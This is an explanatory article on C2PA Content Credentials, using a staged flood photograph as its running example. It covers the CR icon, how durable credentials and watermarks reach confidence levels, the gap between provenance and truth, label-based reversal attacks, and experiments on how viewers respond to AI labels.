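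A file can reach high confidence in only two ways. In 16 combinations, the attached manifest passes its checks and matches the file, and the watermark and fingerprint make no difference. In the other four, the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. Two of those four involve a file with the wrong manifest attached, so the watermark can reveal that a manifest was swapped. A fingerprint never produces high confidence by itself. The 60 combinations aren't equally likely, so the 20 that reach high confidence don't mean that a third of real files would.

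High confidence here means that neither the file nor the signer's statements have changed since signing. Microsoft could also vouch for the accuracy of those statements if its own cloud service had made the file, but not if the file were a photograph from somebody else's camera.

The requirement for an exact match limits what a durable credential can do. If someone deletes the manifest from the flood photograph but leaves the picture data alone, the watermark can lead to the stored manifest and the hash can still match. If someone takes a screenshot, the watermark may lead to the same manifest, but the hash will not match and the result drops to low confidence. The reader then has the record without proof that it describes this exact picture. Young and colleagues recommend that public validators consider showing only high-confidence results, which would exclude the screenshot's, and leave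 the rest to forensic investigators.

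## What the CR icon and a valid credential tell a viewer

Few people who see the flood photograph online will open a validator. Most will rely on what the website or social network displays, which at its simplest is the CR icon, a small pin containing the letters "CR". The pin shows that Content Credentials are attached, but viewers cannot tell from it whether the picture gives a true account of the flood.

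### A pin modelled on the copyright symbol

C2PA introduced the CR icon on 10 October 2023 after two years of research and design. The designers wanted a mark that people would understand immediately, that showed there was more to read and that "conveyed trust". C2PA hoped the icon would become as familiar as the copyright symbol.

Moving the pointer over the icon opens a panel that can list who made or published the picture (if they chose to give a name), where and when they made it, the tools they used (including generative AI) and any later edits. For the flood photograph, the panel could show the camera, the crop and the AI fill in the corner.

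Jenks said at the launch that the icon would help consumers make "quick, informed, and necessary decisions" about what they view and share. The icon itself shows only that a record exists, which makes it hard for a decision to be both quick and informed. The same icon can appear on an AI-generated picture and on a photograph from a war zone, and a viewer has to open the panel and read it to tell them apart.

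Moruzzi, Tallyn and colleagues (2025), in *Content Authenticities*, relate this problem to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, reflective thinking. A simple warning suits someone scrolling through a feed, while a picture editor deciding whether to publish a photograph needs the detailed history.

What viewers see varies between platforms, from LinkedIn's CR pin to Facebook's "AI info" label. Young and colleagues wanted C2PA to push for a common provenance display based on user research. As of January 2026, C2PA had no guidance on how a product's security level should affect the display, so two websites could present the same credential with different degrees of caution.

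The icon is easy to fake. C2PA made it open source and allows people to etch it into pictures, so anyone can paste it onto a picture that has no credentials. An icon in the picture's pixels doesn't open a panel as the website's own icon does. Young and colleagues propose teaching people what the icon means and how to use it. They also suggest that platforms could in future check visible marks against the signed record.

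### Source and truth

The central claim about Content Credentials is that provenance shows where content came from, not whether it is true. Jenks does not appear to have published this claim under his name alone. He came closest in *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*, a Microsoft feature from October 2024, where he told Ho that credentials help people "make more informed decisions". In the same article, his colleague Jessica Young said Microsoft's approach was "not to tell consumers what content is trustworthy".

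In a later report with ten colleagues, Young and Jenks state more directly that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true". They add that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. C2PA similarly accepts in its explainer that provenance alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual".

A viewer who asks whether a picture is "real" may have any of three questions in mind:

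- Is the file unchanged since someone signed it?
- Are the signer's statements about the file accurate?
- Is what the picture conveys true?

The signature and hashes can show that a file is unchanged, apart from any details the tool left out of the hash. The accuracy of the credential's statements depends on whether the camera or program worked properly and the signer was honest. Whether the picture conveys the truth depends on what happened in front of the camera and how someone presents it.

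Suppose the photographer arrives at the flooded street and finds the water only knee-deep. He asks a resident to sit down in it, so that it reaches her chest, and frames the picture as if she were standing. The camera correctly records the time, the place and a digital capture, then signs the file. Nobody edits it afterwards. Every signed statement is accurate, and a validator could rate the manifest "trusted", but the picture shows a far worse flood than the real one.

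Other pictures give different combinations of answers:

| Picture | File unchanged since signing? | Signed statements accurate? | What it conveys true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged flood photograph, honestly signed | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI illustration of an accurate news report, labelled as AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI-generated flood, signed as a camera photograph | Yes | No | No |
| Genuine photograph, saved again by a program that ignores Content Credentials | No | Yes | Yes |

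Provenance can still expose some lies. If somebody reposts last year's flood photograph as a picture of this morning's storm, the signed date contradicts the caption. Young and colleagues also describe the opposite trick, in which an attacker changes an unsigned date to make a picture of a current event look old. Like the Microsoft team, *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) states that valid credentials can document how someone produced a file but do not verify that the event took place.

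### Two meanings of "authentic"

C2PA's publicity has not always kept to this distinction. It launched the icon as "the signal of trustworthy digital content". A viewer who believed that would take the icon on the staged photograph as an endorsement. The same announcement also described the icon more accurately, as a way to see at a glance whether Content Credentials are attached.

The explainer says that Content Credentials make no value judgment about whether provenance data is "true", but it also describes an icon signalling that a file and its provenance are "authentic and intact". C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can cryptographically verify as free from tampering. The staged photograph meets that definition but not the one used by Golaszewski and colleagues, for whom authentic content truthfully represents real events. They write that C2PA provides "provenance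 signals, not proof of authenticity".

Most viewers probably understand "authenticity" as the researchers do. Golaszewski and colleagues warn that some promotional material and public statements have overstated what the technology delivers, and the launch text supports their complaint. Jenks also used the word at a workshop in May 2024, where he presented the specification as an example of "affirmative authenticity", according to *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI* (2024), a report from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The report defines the phrase as a cryptographically secure method of marking content.

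In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust files without credentials, then says that nobody should judge a file purely on whether it has them. Jenks told Ho that people "may become more skeptical of material that lacks specific provenance information". He may be right, but such scepticism would hurt an honest witness who films an atrocity on an old phone. Young and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that, if the public does become more sceptical, validators might need to show when they can't establish provenance, and people would need other evidence to judge the footage.

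### Using an accurate label to discredit a real picture

Viewers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a record that contains no false statement. Young and colleagues call one version of this a "reversal" attack, because it makes authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic.

Suppose a local official wants people to dismiss a genuine photograph of a flood. The official uses a generative AI tool to erase a leaf floating on the water. The tool accurately records that AI modified part of the picture, signs the new version and adds a watermark. The official then posts it. A website that reads only the watermark may display "AI-generated or modified", with no indication of what changed. Viewers could easily conclude that the flood is fake.

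This can happen without an attacker. Moruzzi and colleagues report that LinkedIn and Meta at first marked entire images as AI-generated even when someone had used AI on only a small area. Meta later changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures.

The Microsoft team's remedy is to show the edited region and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original. A viewer could then see that the AI edit removed a leaf and left the water and houses alone. The team also wants social networks to let users download the full manifest or explore it with other tools, since a crowded feed has little room for these details.

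This should work better than a bare label, but only if the editing tool recorded the region, which C2PA doesn't require. The Microsoft team illustrated the idea with a concept design and left detailed user studies to later work. Earlier research offers some support. According to Moruzzi and colleagues, Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that showing viewers the sequence of changes to a piece of content improved their trust and accuracy.

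Another attack leaves the original file untouched. An attacker feeds the real flood photograph into an image generator, gets a close imitation and runs that through an AI detector. The detector correctly identifies the imitation as synthetic, and the attacker presents the result as evidence against the original. Displaying edits would not help here. Young and colleagues argue that only a digital signature on the original offers reliable protection in such a case.

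An attacker can also do the reverse and use a stolen certificate to sign an AI image as a camera photograph. The team wants validators to warn viewers or withhold the result once someone has reported the theft.

### What viewers do with labels

Nobody appears to have published a large experiment on the CR icon itself in 2025 or 2026. The closest detailed evidence is about plain "AI-Generated" labels. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested these labels in April 2025 on 1,354 people recruited online, about half in the United States and half in the European Union.

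Each participant saw 24 simulated social media posts and said whether they believed the claim in each. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones. In each half, six claims were true and six were false, so an AI image was no more likely than a human-made one to accompany a false claim. One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI image. In the last group, a third of the posts were mislabeled, either because an AI image had no label or because a human-made image had one.

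Participants tended to treat the label as a sign that the claim was false. The researchers had also considered whether labels might make people think harder about every claim, but this was not the typical response. The table compares the groups that saw labels with the group that did not.

| Post | Change in correct answers when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim with AI image | Up about 3 percentage points |
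| True claim with AI image | Down about 5 points |
| False claim with human-made image | Down about 3 points |
| True claim with human-made image | No significant change |

These figures are approximate because they come from the odds ratios in the published statistical model. The researchers also gave percentages for false claims with AI images. Participants correctly rejected 84.9 percent of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it did not.

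Overall, labels made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their sensitivity score, a measure of this ability on which zero means guessing, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, that is a drop from about 59 to 58 percent correct. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the shifts between kinds of post are a clearer result.

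About 76 percent of participants who saw the labels still wanted them on real platforms. Many also distrusted them. In the group with perfect labelling, 67 percent said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there were none. The wording of the question may have prompted some of those answers.

An experiment with text had broadly similar results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than online volunteers do. Half saw an article with an AI label and half saw it without. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited other effects.

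The CR icon is meant to reassure, so viewers are more likely to trust too much than too little. Moruzzi and colleagues cite research by Sherman and colleagues in which some users read too much into positive signals and trusted potential misinformation. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants in the 2023 study by Feng and colleagues, which used indicators like C2PA's, confused the credibility of the provenance indicator with that of the content. The 2026 review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* also warns that a label can lead viewers to mistake a credible record for proof that the content is true.

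The surrounding posts also matter. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles, attributed to either a person or AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. Most feeds will mix files with and without credentials for years, so viewers may use the CR icon to sort good from bad, even if C2PA never intended that.

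### Jenks's case for education

Jenks told Smith that everyone needs strategies to identify where content came from and to "think critically about the content they consume". He wanted all organisations, not only media companies, to help their employees and customers do this, because people's media habits have changed even in the past five years. In his Avid interview, he said that many people in the media industry also need to learn what C2PA is.

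His co-authors agree with him about the need for education. The Microsoft report lists an "education gap" first among its findings and relies on media literacy to deal with problems that cryptography can't solve, such as pasted icons and false statements in a record added to an old file.

The experiments suggest that a short explanation won't be enough. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants that the platform labelled images that might be AI-generated, yet people still used the labels to judge claims. Research on warning labels finds that posts without a warning gain credibility when others have one, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* reports that this effect persisted after researchers explained the labelling policy. Jenks is asking for more than one sentence of instruction, but neither he nor the Microsoft team has offered evidence that a longer course would work.

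What people learn also has to stay useful. Ho's article ends by advising readers to check whether the source is reputable, which still makes sense, and to look for misspellings and blurry figures, which helps much less against the realistic AI images now in circulation. At the ITU workshop, Helena Leurent of Consumers International argued that the burden of proof should not fall on consumers at all and that AI-generated content should have clear labels. Her point is a good reason not to use education as an excuse for poor display, although the 2025 experiment shows that even a clear label can mislead.

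### When the signer is a stranger

Even an expert reader of credentials eventually has to decide whether to believe the signer. C2PA gives the example of a well-known publisher. A viewer who knows the publisher can confirm that a picture came from it, which helps against impostors, and can then draw on years of experience with its reporting. But if the certificate names only a camera app, the viewer has no such experience to draw on.

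The World Privacy Forum says C2PA is designed to supply "trust signals about media and its creators". But C2PA's trust list covers only signers, and viewers have to judge the content for themselves.

Sam Gregory, the director of WITNESS, told the ITU workshop that how content was made, its context and how it spreads may matter more than who created it. A manifest can describe how someone made a file, but it contains little information about its context. Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to work alongside reputation services, fact-checking and links to original sources. They advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, mainly because of its security flaws. Fixing those flaws would not reveal that the flood photograph was staged, but a wider shot from another photographer or the resident who sat down in the water could.
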